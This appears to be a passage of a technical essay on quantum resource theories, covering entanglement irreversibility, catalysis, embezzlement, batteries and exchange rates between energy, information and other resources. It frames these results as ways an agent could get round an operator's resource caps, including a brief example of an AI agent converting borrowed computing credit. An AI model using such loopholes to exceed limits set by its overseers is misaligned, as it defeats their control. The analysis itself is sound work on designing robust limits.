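The rate at which ebits can be extracted from ω₃ is the easier part to check. Consider an unentangled state that is |11⟩, |22⟩ or |33⟩ with equal probability. It has weight ⅓ on each of the two states in ω₃'s mixture, while ω₃ has weight ½ on each, so the relative entropy of ω₃ to the unentangled state is log₂(½ ÷ ⅓) = log₂(3/2). No strictly non-entangling operation can extract more ebits than this per copy, and Lami and Regula show that this limit can be reached.

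The argument about the cost uses a quantity that works like a score. A pair scores 2 if it is in either of the states above, −1 if it is in the maximally entangled state, and 0 if its particles do not match. The score for several pairs is the product of their scores, so *n* copies of ω₃ score 2ⁿ. The average score of an unentangled state is between −1 and 1, however many pairs it covers.

When calculating any average, we can treat *k* ebits as 2ᵏ times one unentangled state minus (2ᵏ − 1) times another. A non-entangling operation turns each of these into another unentangled state, so its output from *k* ebits has an average score of at most 2ᵏ + (2ᵏ − 1). Reaching 2ⁿ therefore requires at least *n* ebits. Allowing small errors does not help, because 2ⁿ is the highest possible score and a batch that is almost right must still average almost 2ⁿ.

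No single measure can determine which conversions are possible in this theory. Two ebits can make only two copies of ω₃, but a second law based on regularized relative entropy would allow three, because two ebits have a value of 2 and three copies of ω₃ have about 1.75. Lami and Regula contrast this with coherence and thermodynamics, which are reversible under operations that create none of the resource.

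### How large a small leak can be

The theorems do not contradict each other, and Lami is an author of one proof of each. Brandão and Plenio allow operations to create a small amount of entanglement that vanishes asymptotically, while Lami and Regula allow none. When this small amount is allowed, preparing ω₃ takes only 0.585 ebits per copy and is reversible, which follows from the part of the 2008 argument that the gap did not affect.

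The score shows how large the leak must be. If an operation makes 1,000 copies of ω₃ from about 585 ebits, the final score is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but the ebits account for a factor of only about 2⁵⁸⁶. The operation must therefore turn some unentangled state, whose score is at most 1 in absolute value, into a state with a score of about 2⁴¹⁴. Lami and Regula prove that the cost of ω₃ remains 1 ebit if the leak, measured by either negativity (a common measure of entanglement) or standard robustness, grows more slowly than exponentially.

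Standard robustness differs from generalized robustness only in requiring that the state added to remove the entanglement be unentangled. The two values are far apart for a version of ω₃ whose particles have a million levels. This state is spread evenly over all the matching states except the maximally entangled one. Restoring that missing part, one part in a million, gives an unentangled state, so the generalized robustness of 20 copies is only about 0.00002. That addition doesn't count for standard robustness, because the missing part is itself highly entangled. Removing the entanglement with unentangled states alone takes more than 500,000 units of them for every unit of the original.

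Both measures capture real properties of these 20 copies. No measurement can distinguish them from an unentangled state with more than a 0.002% advantage over guessing, which supports treating their entanglement as negligible. Yet making them exactly with non-entangling operations takes at least 20 ebits. Lami and Regula see no reason in principle to prefer generalized robustness. They point out that standard robustness has a clearer practical meaning, since it determines how much entanglement is needed to make a single copy of a state. They compare the leak to letting thermodynamic operations violate conservation of energy.

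Hayashi and Yamasaki address a different concern, that nobody knows how to carry out all the operations in the larger class. They compare these operations to the infinitely slow processes of textbook thermodynamics, which are also idealizations. The class includes everything physically realizable that creates no entanglement, so its limits will hold whatever technology Alice and Bob acquire. As with other classes chosen from above, this makes the regularized relative entropy a safe upper bound, though real agents may never reach it.

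Theories also differ in whether the measure or the order comes first. Lieb and Yngvason start with an order and find that a single number describes it. Brandão and Plenio have to choose a measure before they can say which operations are free, so their order depends on that choice, and a slightly different choice makes the theory irreversible. Fritz regards the order as fundamental and rejects the idea that every resource should have a unique value. Lead, for example, is useful in batteries but also toxic, and its value depends on what else one can do with it. Starting with the order seems safer for a cap, since an operator can list what an agent is able to do without first deciding how to measure the result.

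Irreversibility alone does not weaken a cap. If Alice and Bob have 1,000 ebits and cannot create more entanglement, the regularized relative entropy limits them to about 1,710 copies of ω₃. They can make only 1,000, so a cap based on that quantity is looser than necessary but still holds. If an operator relied on the stricter limit of 1,000 copies but tolerated a leak that looked negligible by generalized robustness, Alice and Bob could end up with about 1,710. Any tolerance for leaks therefore has to be measured in the quantity the cap is meant to limit.

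## Catalysts, batteries and other borrowed resources

A cap that limits what an agent can reach with its own resources can fail when the agent borrows something. A limit of 0.2 on T₃, the weight outside a state's two largest terms, seemed to let Alice and Bob keep p = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) while preventing them from reaching q = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0) with certainty. But they can reach q with certainty if they borrow one entangled pair, which they later return in exactly its original state.

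### A loan that makes a conversion possible

Jonathan and Plenio imagine a banker called Scrooge who lends Alice and Bob a pair with the list (0.6, 0.4) and insists on getting the same state back. Combined with p, this pair makes a state with eight terms, and each term's weight is the product of one entry from each list. Nielsen's theorem then applies to the partial sums of these products, sorted from largest to smallest.

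| Entries added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p with the loan | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1 |
| q with the loan | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each number in the second row is at least as large as the one above it, so LOCC can convert p and the borrowed pair into q and the borrowed pair with certainty. The borrowed pair is a catalyst, a resource that makes a conversion possible and comes back unchanged.

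Without the loan, the conversion was blocked because the two largest entries add up to 0.8 for p but only 0.75 for q. The loan splits every entry into parts of 60% and 40%. The two largest entries of q split into 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, which still add up to 0.75. But the third entry of q supplies another 0.15, which replaces the 0.10 among the four largest parts and raises their sum to 0.80. The sum for p stays at 0.8 because its smaller entries split into parts too small to replace any of its four largest.

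A catalyst has to suit the particular conversion. A maximally entangled pair splits every term into equal halves, which leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot catalyse anything. Among catalysts with two terms, only those whose larger term is between 0.6 and 0.625 allow p to be converted into q. Jonathan and Plenio knew of no general formula for finding catalysts, so they searched numerically. *Quantum Qomrades* shows that this need for tailoring is typical, since in a broad class of theories a catalyst that has to work for every initial state allows no new conversions.

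Catalysts can also make a conversion more likely to succeed without guaranteeing it. Alice and Bob can turn (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) into (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) with 80% probability on their own, and about 90% if they borrow a pair with the list (0.65, 0.35). If some catalyst makes a forbidden conversion possible, no catalyst can make the reverse conversion possible, so they can't use borrowing to gain resources by converting back and forth.

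### Monotones that survive borrowing

T₃ rises from 0.2 to 0.25 when p becomes q, so it is not a monotone for agents who can borrow catalysts. T₂, which is 1 minus the largest entry, and T₄, which is the smallest entry of a four-term list, remain monotones for these agents. The largest entry of a combined list is the product of the largest entries of the two original lists, so a catalyst multiplies it by the same factor before and after the conversion, and the factor cancels. The same is true of the smallest entry. The only tail sums of a three-term list are the smallest entry and 1 minus the largest, so catalysts cannot make new conversions certain between pure states with three terms or fewer.

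Additive monotones survive for a similar reason. If a catalyst c helps convert x into y, then

f(x) + f(c) ≥ f(y) + f(c),

and subtracting f(c) leaves f(x) ≥ f(y). The only requirement is that f(c) is finite. *Catalysis in Quantum Information Theory* adds the converse point that if even one catalyst is useful in a theory, any complete set of monotones must include one that is not additive.

For pure entangled states, the relevant additive monotones are the Rényi entropies,

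H_α = log₂(Σλᵢ^α)/(1 − α),

with one for each α from 0 upwards. At α = 0 this is the logarithm of the number of non-zero terms, near α = 1 it approaches the ordinary entropy, and for very large α it approaches minus the logarithm of the largest entry.

| α | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.42 |
| ∞ | 1.32 | 1 |

Klimesh and Turgut found the exact test in 2007. Unless the two states are equivalent, some catalyst can convert the first into the second exactly when the first has a higher Rényi entropy for every α ≥ 0 (a tie is allowed at α = 0) and meets similar conditions for negative α. This test replaces the three tail sums with infinitely many conditions, but it permits more conversions.

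### Catalysts that stay correlated

Scrooge will probably inspect only the pair he gets back, so Alice and Bob can return it in the right state but correlated with something they have kept. This is called correlated catalysis, and it allows much more than strict catalysis does.

Suppose an agent has two correlated systems and borrows a separate copy of the second. It keeps the copy and returns the original. Taken alone, the returned system is in the state the lender expects, but the agent now holds two uncorrelated systems. Any quantity that remains a monotone under correlated catalysis must therefore be at least as high for correlated systems as for the same systems without their correlations. Most quantities built from Rényi entropies don't meet this condition. Relative entropy is the only continuous member of its family that does.

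A single quantity can then determine which conversions are possible. Datta and colleagues describe two such theories, in which the catalyst's state must be restored exactly but the overall result may have an arbitrarily small error. For coherence, with a suitable choice of free operations, a conversion is possible exactly when the final state's relative entropy of coherence is no higher than the initial state's. A state's relative entropy of coherence is the amount by which its entropy would increase if it lost all its superpositions. For thermodynamics with Gibbs-preserving operations, the quantity is free energy.

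The atom in contact with a heat bath required work to change, even though its free energy fell. With a correlated catalyst, the same change requires no work. When such a catalyst is available, the entropy of entanglement determines which pure entangled states can be converted into which others. Alice and Bob can therefore turn p into a state as close as they like to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0), which has lower entropy than p. A strict catalyst could not help them do this, because the largest entry would have to fall from 0.4 to ⅓. Entropy overestimated what Alice and Bob could do alone, but it is about right when they can borrow a correlated catalyst.

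The correlations are a drawback if a lender reuses the catalyst, because successive borrowers end up with systems that are correlated with one another. *Catalysis in Quantum Information Theory* reports that these correlations can be made as small as one likes in many theories, but only with larger and larger catalysts.

### Embezzlement

*Catalysis of entanglement and other quantum resources* (2022) requires the catalyst's own state to be returned exactly, because any tolerance allows embezzlement. Van Dam and Hayden showed in *Embezzling Entangled Quantum States* (2002) that if the catalyst may change by a fixed amount, however small, and is large enough, Alice and Bob can extract any entangled state they want.

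The borrowed state has n terms with weights proportional to

1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, …

If Alice and Bob also had one ebit, each weight would split into two halves, giving

1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 1/6, 1/6, …

The lists agree at every second position. The differences at the other positions add up to at most about 0.69, while the whole list adds up to roughly the natural logarithm of n, so the mismatched share of the weight shrinks as n grows. Alice and Bob only have to relabel their terms to make the first list approximate the second, which they can do without communicating.

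With 100 qubits in each laboratory, about 1% of the weight is out of place. Local relabelling cannot create entanglement, so Alice and Bob still have about 56 ebits in total, whereas an intact catalyst and a new ebit would have about 57. A 1% error can account for the missing ebit because small changes to a very large number of terms can add up to a large change in entropy. The possible change is roughly the size of the disturbance times the number of qubits, which here is 1% of 100, or one ebit. Van Dam and Hayden use this relation to show that no other catalyst could do much better. A 1% tolerance that is reasonable for a loan of one pair therefore allows the loss of an ebit when the loan is 100 pairs.

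Another method resembles pilfering from a warehouse. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reusability of Quantum Catalysts*, analyse a loan of many good entangled pairs, each slightly imperfect. Alice and Bob shuffle a poor pair of their own into the stock and take out a pair at random. If the stock is large enough, one more poor pair is lost in the ordinary variation. If they borrow n − 1 pairs and repeat the trick with a new poor pair each time, the average improvement in round r is

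(1 − 1/n)^r × (F_good − F_poor),

where F measures how close a pair is to a maximally entangled one. With 99 borrowed pairs and a difference of 0.5 in F, the improvement starts at 0.495 and stays above 0.25 for 68 rounds, by which time about half the stock is poor. A lender who compared each return only with the previous one could miss the whole decline. The tolerance has to apply to the total change since the first loan.

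Embezzlement also works for resources other than entanglement. *Multipartite Embezzlement of Entanglement* (2024) describes a second family of embezzling states, due to Leung, Toner and Watrous, whose construction works in large classes of resource theories and requires little more than free swaps of subsystems. In thermodynamics, according to *Revisiting Pure State Transformations with Zero Communication* (2023), embezzlement lets an agent violate the second law using a catalyst that is returned almost unchanged.

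If f(c) is finite, embezzlement must disturb the catalyst, because the inequality for additive monotones would otherwise fail. Much recent work concerns infinite systems, where this obstacle disappears. *Relativistic Quantum Fields Are Universal Entanglement Embezzlers* (2024) proves that Alice and Bob could extract any finite entangled state from such a field with as little disturbance as they like. *Explicit C∗-algebraic Protocol for Exact Universal Embezzlement of Entanglement* (2025) gives the first explicit procedure for doing so exactly, with one catalyst for all target states. *Embezzlement as a "Self-Test" for Infinite Copies of Entangled States* (2025) argues the converse, that a catalyst allowing exact embezzlement must contain infinitely many copies of an entangled state. Even where embezzlement is possible in principle, the operations may be too complex to perform, and *The complexity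 of entanglement embezzlement* (2024) investigates this limit.

A lender with finite stock can protect it by choosing the right measure of how much a borrowed state has changed when it is returned. *Catalysis in Quantum Information Theory* suggests limiting the change in entropy, or the largest change in any of a set of monotones, instead of how easily a measurement could tell the returned state from the original. The lender can also restrict what it lends. *Renyi-entropic bounds on quantum communication* points out that Alice and Bob can make any conversion without communicating if they may borrow any entangled state, but they cannot make every conversion this way if they may borrow only maximally entangled states, even in unlimited numbers.

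### Batteries and the swap

Exact catalysts do not make all entanglement reversible. Some noisy states, called bound entangled states, take ebits to make but yield none, even with a catalyst. In *Second Law of Entanglement Manipulation with Entanglement Battery*, Ganardi, Kondra and colleagues (2024) get reversibility by allowing the borrowed system, which they call a battery, to come back in a completely different state, provided that its entanglement, according to a chosen measure E, has not fallen.

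They prove that if E is an additive monotone and always finite, Alice and Bob can convert x into y with the help of some battery exactly when E(x) ≥ E(y). To see that E cannot rise, let the battery start in state b and end in state b′. LOCC cannot increase the total, so

E(y) + E(b′) ≤ E(x) + E(b).

Since E(b′) is at least E(b), E(y) is at most E(x).

Every conversion within this limit is possible if the battery starts in the state y. Alice swaps her half of x with her half of the battery, and Bob does the same with his. They now have y, and the battery is in the state x. The lender accepts the battery back because E(x) ≥ E(y). With entropy as the measure, Alice and Bob can hand over p and receive q, and the lender gains 0.22 ebits. The procedure does not turn p into q, and it works only because the lender already had q.

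In bulk, the conversion rate is E(x)/E(y), so every conversion is reversible, provided E also meets a further condition: a vanishing error per copy must change E by a vanishing amount per copy. Squashed entanglement, a measure based on the correlations that remain between Alice and Bob when a third party knows as much as possible, meets all the conditions. Relative entropy is not additive for every state, but it is for ω₃, Lami and Regula's example of irreversibility. If the lender measures the stock by relative entropy, Alice and Bob can convert about 585 ebits into 1,000 copies of ω₃ and back. Lami and Regula's proof still holds, because it does not cover conversions that use a lender with a suitable stock.

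Ganardi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for thermodynamics. If the only rule is that the battery's free energy must not fall, an agent can make any conversion that does not raise the free energy of its own system, even one that creates superpositions of different energies. The battery can lose coherence in supplying these superpositions, because the rule checks only its free energy. If the lender instead checked a complete set of monotones and none had fallen, free operations could restore the battery to its original state, and the loan would amount to ordinary catalysis.

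### A ledger with one number

Depending on which measure the lender checks, Alice and Bob can end up with more copies of a state than they started with. Logarithmic negativity is additive, and for a pure state it equals 2 log₂(√λ₁ + … + √λ_d). For the pair (0.8, 0.2) it is about 0.848, although the pair's entropy is only 0.722 ebits. If the lender checks logarithmic negativity, Alice and Bob can exchange 1,000 such pairs for 848 ebits. Each pair takes only 0.722 ebits to make in bulk, so they can then use LOCC to make about 1,175 nearly perfect copies of the original pair. Ganardi and colleagues call this self-dilution.

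The extra copies come from the battery, which has lost about 126 ebits of entropy while its logarithmic negativity has stayed the same. Alice and Bob cannot repeat this process to gain ebits indefinitely. Exact copies of all 1,175 pairs would have a logarithmic negativity of about 996, but the imperfect copies still have at most 848, since LOCC cannot raise it. A tiny error in the state accounts for this large difference in the measure. The theorem therefore holds, and so would a cap on logarithmic negativity, but a cap on the number of usable pairs would fail.

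Geometric entanglement is a much worse choice. For a pure state it is 1 minus the largest entry, which is T₂. It equals ½ both for an ebit and for a state with one entry of ½ and the other half of the weight spread evenly over 2²⁰ terms, though the second state has an entropy of 11 ebits. A lender who checks only T₂ would lend the second state and accept a single ebit in return, and the borrower's gain grows without limit as the number of terms increases. T₂ remains a monotone under strict catalysis, so a monotone that is safe when the whole loan must come back can be useless as the only check on what comes back. Additivity alone does not fix this, because minus the logarithm of the largest entry is additive for pure states and allows the same exchange.

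The fruit bowl example illustrates the problem without quantum mechanics. Suppose eating is the only free operation, and a lender values an apple at two bananas and checks only the total value of what it gets back. An agent with five apples can borrow ten bananas and repay the loan with its apples. It keeps the ten bananas, as if it had used the stall, so a cap on bananas alone fails again. A cap of ten on 2a + b holds after repayment, but during the loan the agent has five apples and ten bananas, worth 20. An operator worried about what the agent could do before repaying has to count borrowed goods as well.

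A cap on an additive quantity g still holds when an agent borrows if the lender makes sure that its own stock of g does not fall. Checking some other quantity is not enough. For example, if an operator lends an AI agent computing credit and accepts anything of equal dollar value as repayment, the agent can exchange dollars for computing power at the lender's prices, and only a cap on total dollar value will hold.

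### Restricting a network whose users can borrow

In *Censorship of quantum resources against quantum catalysis*, Pinske and Mølmer (2026) design a restriction to account for borrowing. An agency runs a quantum network and wants ordinary subscribers to send only free states, so it passes every message through a filter that leaves free states unchanged and degrades all others. Censorship is secure if users cannot restore any degraded state to its original form by free operations, even when they work together. The danger is account sharing, in which people with unrestricted access help the censored users.

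For coherence, the filter mixes each message with a version of itself that has no superpositions. This is secure against censored users acting alone, but its security against account sharing depends on which joint operations the users and their helpers can perform. Swapping two systems creates no coherence, so a common definition of the free operations includes it. A helper with a copy of the original state can then swap it for the degraded one, as in the battery theorem. If the users and helpers can perform only local operations that create no coherence, coordinated by classical messages, the helpers' states make nothing new possible and the censorship is secure. The agency doesn't have to stop people from owning coherent states, as long as nobody can move them to a censored user.

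Banning swaps is not always enough. In the theory of asymmetry, the filter turns each message by a random amount, so the receiver loses track of the message's orientation. If there are finitely many possible orientations, helpers can supply a reference state that distinguishes them perfectly, which lets the users restore any message without using up the reference. With a continuous range of orientations, no pure reference state can do this perfectly without being used up, so each restored message uses up some of what the helpers supply.

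Pinske and Mølmer's standard of security is also weaker than a cap. Their filter for coherence counts as secure even if it removes only a tenth of the coherence, because the users cannot recover the exact original, but they could still do a great deal with the other nine-tenths. To limit how much gets through, the agency would need to choose a monotone, set a maximum value for it, and make sure that neither borrowing nor many small deliveries could take a user above that maximum.

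## Exchange rates between several resources

An operator can set a separate cap on each of several resources. These caps hold as long as the agent cannot exchange one resource for another. If the agent can trade them freely at a fixed rate, the separate caps fail, and the operator can at most cap a weighted total of the resources, with weights set by that rate.

### One theory for each constraint

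*The first law of general quantum resource theories* (Sparaciari, del Rio and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent with several resources by starting with an ordinary resource theory for each constraint. The combined theory's free operations are those that are free in every separate theory. They cannot raise any of the original monotones, so a cap on each monotone holds separately. Any sum of these monotones with positive weights is also a monotone.

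For example, an atom with two energy levels can be described by a theory of energy or a theory of information. In the theory of energy, free operations cannot raise the atom's average energy, and the free state is the lower level. In the theory of information, as in the theory of nonuniformity, free operations can add randomness but not remove it, and the free state is the completely mixed one. Information here means a system's maximum entropy minus its actual entropy, measured in bits. An atom that is certainly in its lower level has one bit of information, and a completely mixed atom has none.

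The combined theory has no free states. A free state would have to be reachable from every state, but an atom in its lower level cannot change to any other state without energy, and a completely mixed atom cannot change to any other state without information, so no state is reachable from both. Other combinations do have free states. In a theory that combines coherence and information, for example, the completely mixed state is free because it is free in both of the original theories.

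### A battery for each resource

When an agent turns many copies of one resource into fewer copies of another, the usual conversion rate lets it make up the difference with free states, which is impossible in a theory that has none. Sparaciari and colleagues therefore keep the number of copies fixed and attach a battery for each resource, using one monotone per battery to measure its contents. Each battery can gain or lose only its own resource, so the energy battery's information stays the same when its energy changes. A single unrestricted battery would make every conversion possible through a swap. Separate batteries prevent this because none can accept a state that would change its content of another resource.

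Their main assumption, asymptotic equivalence, is that free operations can convert many copies of one state into the same number of copies of another, and back again, exactly when the two states have the same value of every monotone per copy. As with ordinary bulk conversion, the process may have a vanishing error and use a seed that becomes negligible per copy.

Under this assumption, converting x into y changes each battery by the difference between x and y in the corresponding monotone, and converting y back into x reverses the change. If some further conditions hold, such as tiny errors having a negligible effect per copy, each resource has only one possible measure apart from the choice of unit. So an operator who caps bulk quantities in such a theory does not have to choose between measures of the same resource.

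The atom in the thermo-majorization example has levels separated by kT ln 2, and at equilibrium it is in the upper level one-third of the time. If that separation is one unit of energy, converting atoms from the lower level to equilibrium takes ⅓ of a unit per atom from the energy battery and adds 0.918 bits per atom to the information battery. An agent with plenty of information but no energy cannot carry out this conversion, because the theory so far provides no way to exchange bits for energy.

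### What makes something a bank

Sparaciari and colleagues introduce exchange with the example of someone who wants to change pounds into euros. The customer expects three things of a bank. It gives out one currency only if it receives the other. It has a definite exchange rate, which may differ from another bank's. One customer's transaction does not change the rate for the next. They add that their banks charge no interest or fees.

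In the formal theory, a bank is a large collection of systems in a suitable state. Any other state with less of one resource must have more of the other. Otherwise, an agent could move the bank into a state with less of one resource and keep the difference without giving up any of the other. Atoms at equilibrium meet this condition because any state with less average energy is less random, so it contains more information.

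If the energy of each possible bank state is plotted against its information, the exchange rate is the slope of the curve at the bank's own state. If an atom is in its upper level with probability *p*, a small change in *p* trades energy for information at a rate of log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*) bits per unit of energy. At equilibrium *p* is ⅓, so the rate is one bit per unit of energy.

A trade changes a larger bank less, as measured by the weighted sum of energy and information that the bank has to preserve. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 units of energy from a bank of a million of these atoms, which lowers *p* by 0.001. The bank must absorb about 1,003 bits in return, because the curve bends away from the straight line that represents the original rate. With a billion atoms, it must absorb only about 1,000.003 bits. The bank's energy and information each change by about 1,000 whatever its size, but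 the change in the weighted sum shrinks towards zero as the bank grows.

The bank must also contain some of each resource to trade in both directions. For example, atoms in their lower level can accept energy but cannot supply it.

### The interconversion theorem

Let ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ be the amounts that the two batteries gain. The theorem is that, in the limit of an infinitely large bank, the only restriction on an exchange is

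αΔW₁ + βΔW₂ = 0,

where α and β are positive weights fixed by the bank's state. The agent can gain as much as it likes of either resource if it can pay for it with the other.

The proof assumes asymptotic equivalence and measures each resource by the relative entropy to the set of states that contain none of it. Each set must include its boundary, all mixtures of its members, and a state of full rank. The only state that contains no energy is the lower level, and for this resource average energy can replace relative entropy. Exchange in both directions also requires that the sets have no state in common.

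The strongest assumption is that the states of *n* systems that contain none of a resource are just *n* independent copies of such states for one system. Together with the requirement about mixtures, this means that each set of resource-free states contains only one state. The theory of information satisfies the assumption because its only resource-free state is the completely mixed state. Entanglement theory violates it because there are many separable states, and because Alice's own particles may be entangled with one another.

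Sparaciari and colleagues nevertheless calculate an exchange rate between energy and entanglement for pairs of qubits whose lowest-energy state is maximally entangled. Their bank consists of pairs that are in this state with probability *p*, which is above ½. Gaining one ebit takes energy equal to the gap between the energy levels divided by log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is half the gap when *p* = 0.8. To get this result, they restrict the possible states and require free operations to preserve only some of the separable states. Some of these operations can create entanglement from other separable states, so the exchange rate would be a poor basis for a cap on agents who can prepare any separable state.

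### Exchanging information for energy, and back

A heat bath is the standard example of a bank. If a box contains a single gas particle and is surrounded by a bath at temperature T, an experimenter who knows which half of the box the particle is in has one bit of information.

To turn the bit into energy, the experimenter puts a movable partition in the middle of the box and attaches it to a weight. The particle pushes the partition into the empty half and raises the weight. A single particle in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, so the work done as the volume slowly doubles is

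∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvins, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The energy comes from the bath, which keeps the one-particle gas at a constant temperature as it expands. At the end, the particle could be anywhere in the box, so the experimenter has used up the bit.

The reverse process starts with the particle at an unknown position in the box. The experimenter slowly pushes a partition from one end to the middle, which takes kT ln 2 of work. This energy passes into the bath as heat, and the particle is now certain to be in the remaining half. This is Landauer's erasure, which uses energy to reset a memory of unknown content to a known value. If both processes are slow enough, a round trip loses no work. If the experimenter hurries, expansion yields less than kT ln 2 and compression takes more, so the exchange rate depends on the direction of the conversion.

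At this rate, the eight billion bits in a gigabyte of memory known to contain only zeros would yield only about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules at 300 kelvins. An energy limit set in joules would therefore barely restrict how many bits an agent could reset.

### The first law

With a bank available, the agent no longer has to supply a fixed amount of each resource to convert x into y. In bulk, the changes in the batteries have to satisfy only

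αΔW₁ + βΔW₂ = D(x) − D(y),

where D is the relative entropy to the bank's state. Sparaciari and colleagues call this the first law of resource theories. For energy and information, D is proportional to free energy above its equilibrium value. If heat is defined as temperature times the change in entropy, the relation becomes the textbook first law, that the energy a system gains is the heat it absorbs minus the work it does.

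In the earlier example, taking an atom from its lower level to equilibrium used ⅓ of a unit of energy and released 0.918 bits. With the heat bath as a bank, energy exchanges for information at one unit per bit, so only the total gain of 0.585 is fixed. Per atom, the agent can gain 0.585 bits with no change in its energy, or 0.585 units of energy with no change in its information. It can also spend 10 bits and receive 10.585 units of energy. An agent with no energy in its battery can therefore carry out the conversion.

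### When one resource can measure the others

A single weighted sum resembles a price. *Currencies in resource theories* (Krämer and del Rio, 2016) works out when one kind of resource can measure the value of the others. Such a currency must be ordered, meaning that of any two amounts, at least one can be converted into the other. It must also be universal for the resources of interest, meaning that each resource can be made from some amount of currency and converted into some amount, possibly zero. Ebits and raised weights are standard examples.

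These two properties are enough to define the cost and yield of every resource. If x yields more currency than y costs, the agent can convert x into y by selling x and buying y. Cost and yield are monotones, so they also rule out any conversion that would increase either. They settle all the remaining cases only if the currency is tight, meaning that each resource yields exactly as much currency as it costs. Ebits are not tight for single copies of p, which cost more ebits than they yield. Krämer and del Rio note that most quantum theories have no known currency that is tight for every resource.

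A conversion has a price only if the agent can also spend currency without disturbing its other resources. The currency is fair if the price does not depend on how much the agent already has. With an unfair currency, a rich customer may get a discount, whereas someone with only a large banknote may overpay because the seller has no change. If a currency is both tight and fair, the price of converting x into y is the difference between their values.

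An unfair currency can make a cap look safer than it is. Some resources let an agent generate currency and keep the resource, but only if it starts with enough currency. Krämer and del Rio compare this to a house that brings in rent every month but takes a large investment to buy. Someone who tested an agent only with small budgets would never see this happen. With a fair currency, there can be no such threshold, and a single resource of this kind, which they call a Midas resource, would let the agent create currency from nothing, up to whatever maximum exists.

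Exchange rates also depend on what people know. Suppose a qubit is in either |0⟩ or |1⟩, but nobody knows which, and free operations can only add noise. Making a qubit that fits this description takes one bit, but its yield is zero, because no free operation turns both possibilities into the same pure state. Anyone who learned which state it was in could use the full bit. An operator who doesn't know exactly what an agent holds should therefore value its holdings as the most valuable state consistent with what the operator knows.

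Sometimes no single currency is enough. In thermodynamics, work can be used to create any state without superpositions of different energies, but no amount of work can create those superpositions. Krämer and del Rio suggest using several currencies, for example one for work and one for coherence, which may or may not be exchangeable for each other.

### Caps when there is one bank

Suppose an operator wants to limit an agent to 100 pounds and 60 euros. Without a bank, the agent can start at both limits. But if a bank exchanges pounds and euros in either direction at 1.20 euros per pound, with no fee, an agent that starts at both limits can exceed either one, finishing with 150 pounds and no euros or with 180 euros and no pounds.

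The weighted total, 1.2 times the number of pounds plus the number of euros, starts at 180, and no exchange changes it. But to keep both original promises, the operator would have to limit this total to 60, because the agent can turn everything it has into euros. The agent could then never have more than 50 pounds, even though the operator was willing to allow 100. With a bank, the operator must therefore either accept more of some resource or allow much less overall.

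The same thing happens in the quantum theory, where Sparaciari and colleagues show that the separate measures are no longer monotones if an agent can freely add systems in the bank's state. With the heat bath, an agent can swap an atom in its lower level for one from the bath and gain energy, or swap a completely mixed atom for one from the bath and gain information. In bulk, the only remaining measure is the weighted sum, which is again the relative entropy to the bank's state up to a constant factor.

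A single bank can connect more than two resources. Guryanova, Popescu and colleagues (2015), in *Thermodynamics of quantum systems with multiple conserved quantities*, consider a bath that exchanges several conserved quantities, which might include energy, angular momentum or the number of particles. If Wᵢ is the amount of quantity i that the agent extracts using only the bath, the second law becomes

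β₁W₁ + β₂W₂ + … ≤ 0,

where each βᵢ is the bath's inverse temperature for that quantity. For two quantities, the exchange rate is the ratio of their inverse temperatures, as *Quantum thermodynamics with multiple conserved quantities* (2018) explains. There is no limit on how much of any one quantity the agent can extract, provided that it supplies enough of another. Guryanova and colleagues also cite work showing that an agent can erase information without spending any energy if it pays in angular momentum instead. A cap on energy alone would not restrict such an agent.

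The paper gives explicit procedures that get arbitrarily close to the limit when all the quantities can have definite values together. When they cannot, the inequality still holds, which is what matters for a cap, but the paper leaves open whether an agent with a separate battery for each quantity can reach the limit while conserving every quantity exactly.

The operator also has to use the weights for the bank the agent trades with. Suppose an agent has 1,000 bits and no stored energy, and the operator values each bit at the 300-kelvin rate, for a total of about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. If the agent trades with a 400-kelvin bath instead, it can get 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, a third more than the operator allowed for.

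### Two banks with different rates

Access to both baths is much worse for the operator. The agent can exchange 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work for a bit at 300 kelvins, then exchange the bit for 3.83 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 400 kelvins. It can repeat this cycle and gain work each time. The cycle is an ideal heat engine, so the work gained is 25% of the heat taken from the hotter bath, the Carnot limit for these temperatures.

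If both baths are unlimited, the agent can acquire unlimited energy. No positive weights can cap a weighted total of energy and information, because weights that match one bath's exchange rate do not match the other's. In Krämer and del Rio's terms, the two baths together are a Midas resource, although neither bath is one alone.

Wojewódka-Ściążko, Puchała and Korzekwa (2023), in *Resource engines*, extend the idea to other constraints. A system passes back and forth between Alice and Bob, who each apply free operations from a different theory, and the researchers ask whether the two can eventually carry out every operation and how many turns it takes. In an example involving coherence, Alice can rotate a qubit only about one axis and Bob only about another. Neither can create superpositions of their own pair of basis states, but by alternating they can produce any rotation, and so turn any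 pure state into any other. *A Study in Thermal* (2025) describes the aim of such engines as driving states that are free in one theory far outside the free states of both.

Every monotone of either theory therefore remains a cap when one agent must obey both sets of rules, but when two agents with different permissions work together, only a quantity that is a monotone in both theories remains a cap.

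Real banks are finite, so an agent can extract only a limited amount of work from them. *A Resource Theory for Work and Heat* (Sparaciari, Oppenheim and Fritz, 2016) treats heat reservoirs as resources that an agent can use up, so no state is free. Many non-interacting systems can then be plotted by their average energy and entropy, and the diagram gives the efficiency of an engine with finite reservoirs. For example, an ideal engine running between two half-kilogram pieces of copper, initially at 300 and 400 kelvins, produces roughly 1,400 joules of work before they reach the same temperature. The two banks then have the same exchange rate, so the engine can't extract any more work.

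An operator can use the same accounting for a cap by counting everything in the banks the agent can reach as part of the agent's holdings. Trading then only moves resources within the total, so separate caps on energy and information hold again. But the caps must be large enough to cover the banks' contents, which may be far more than the operator wants the agent to have.

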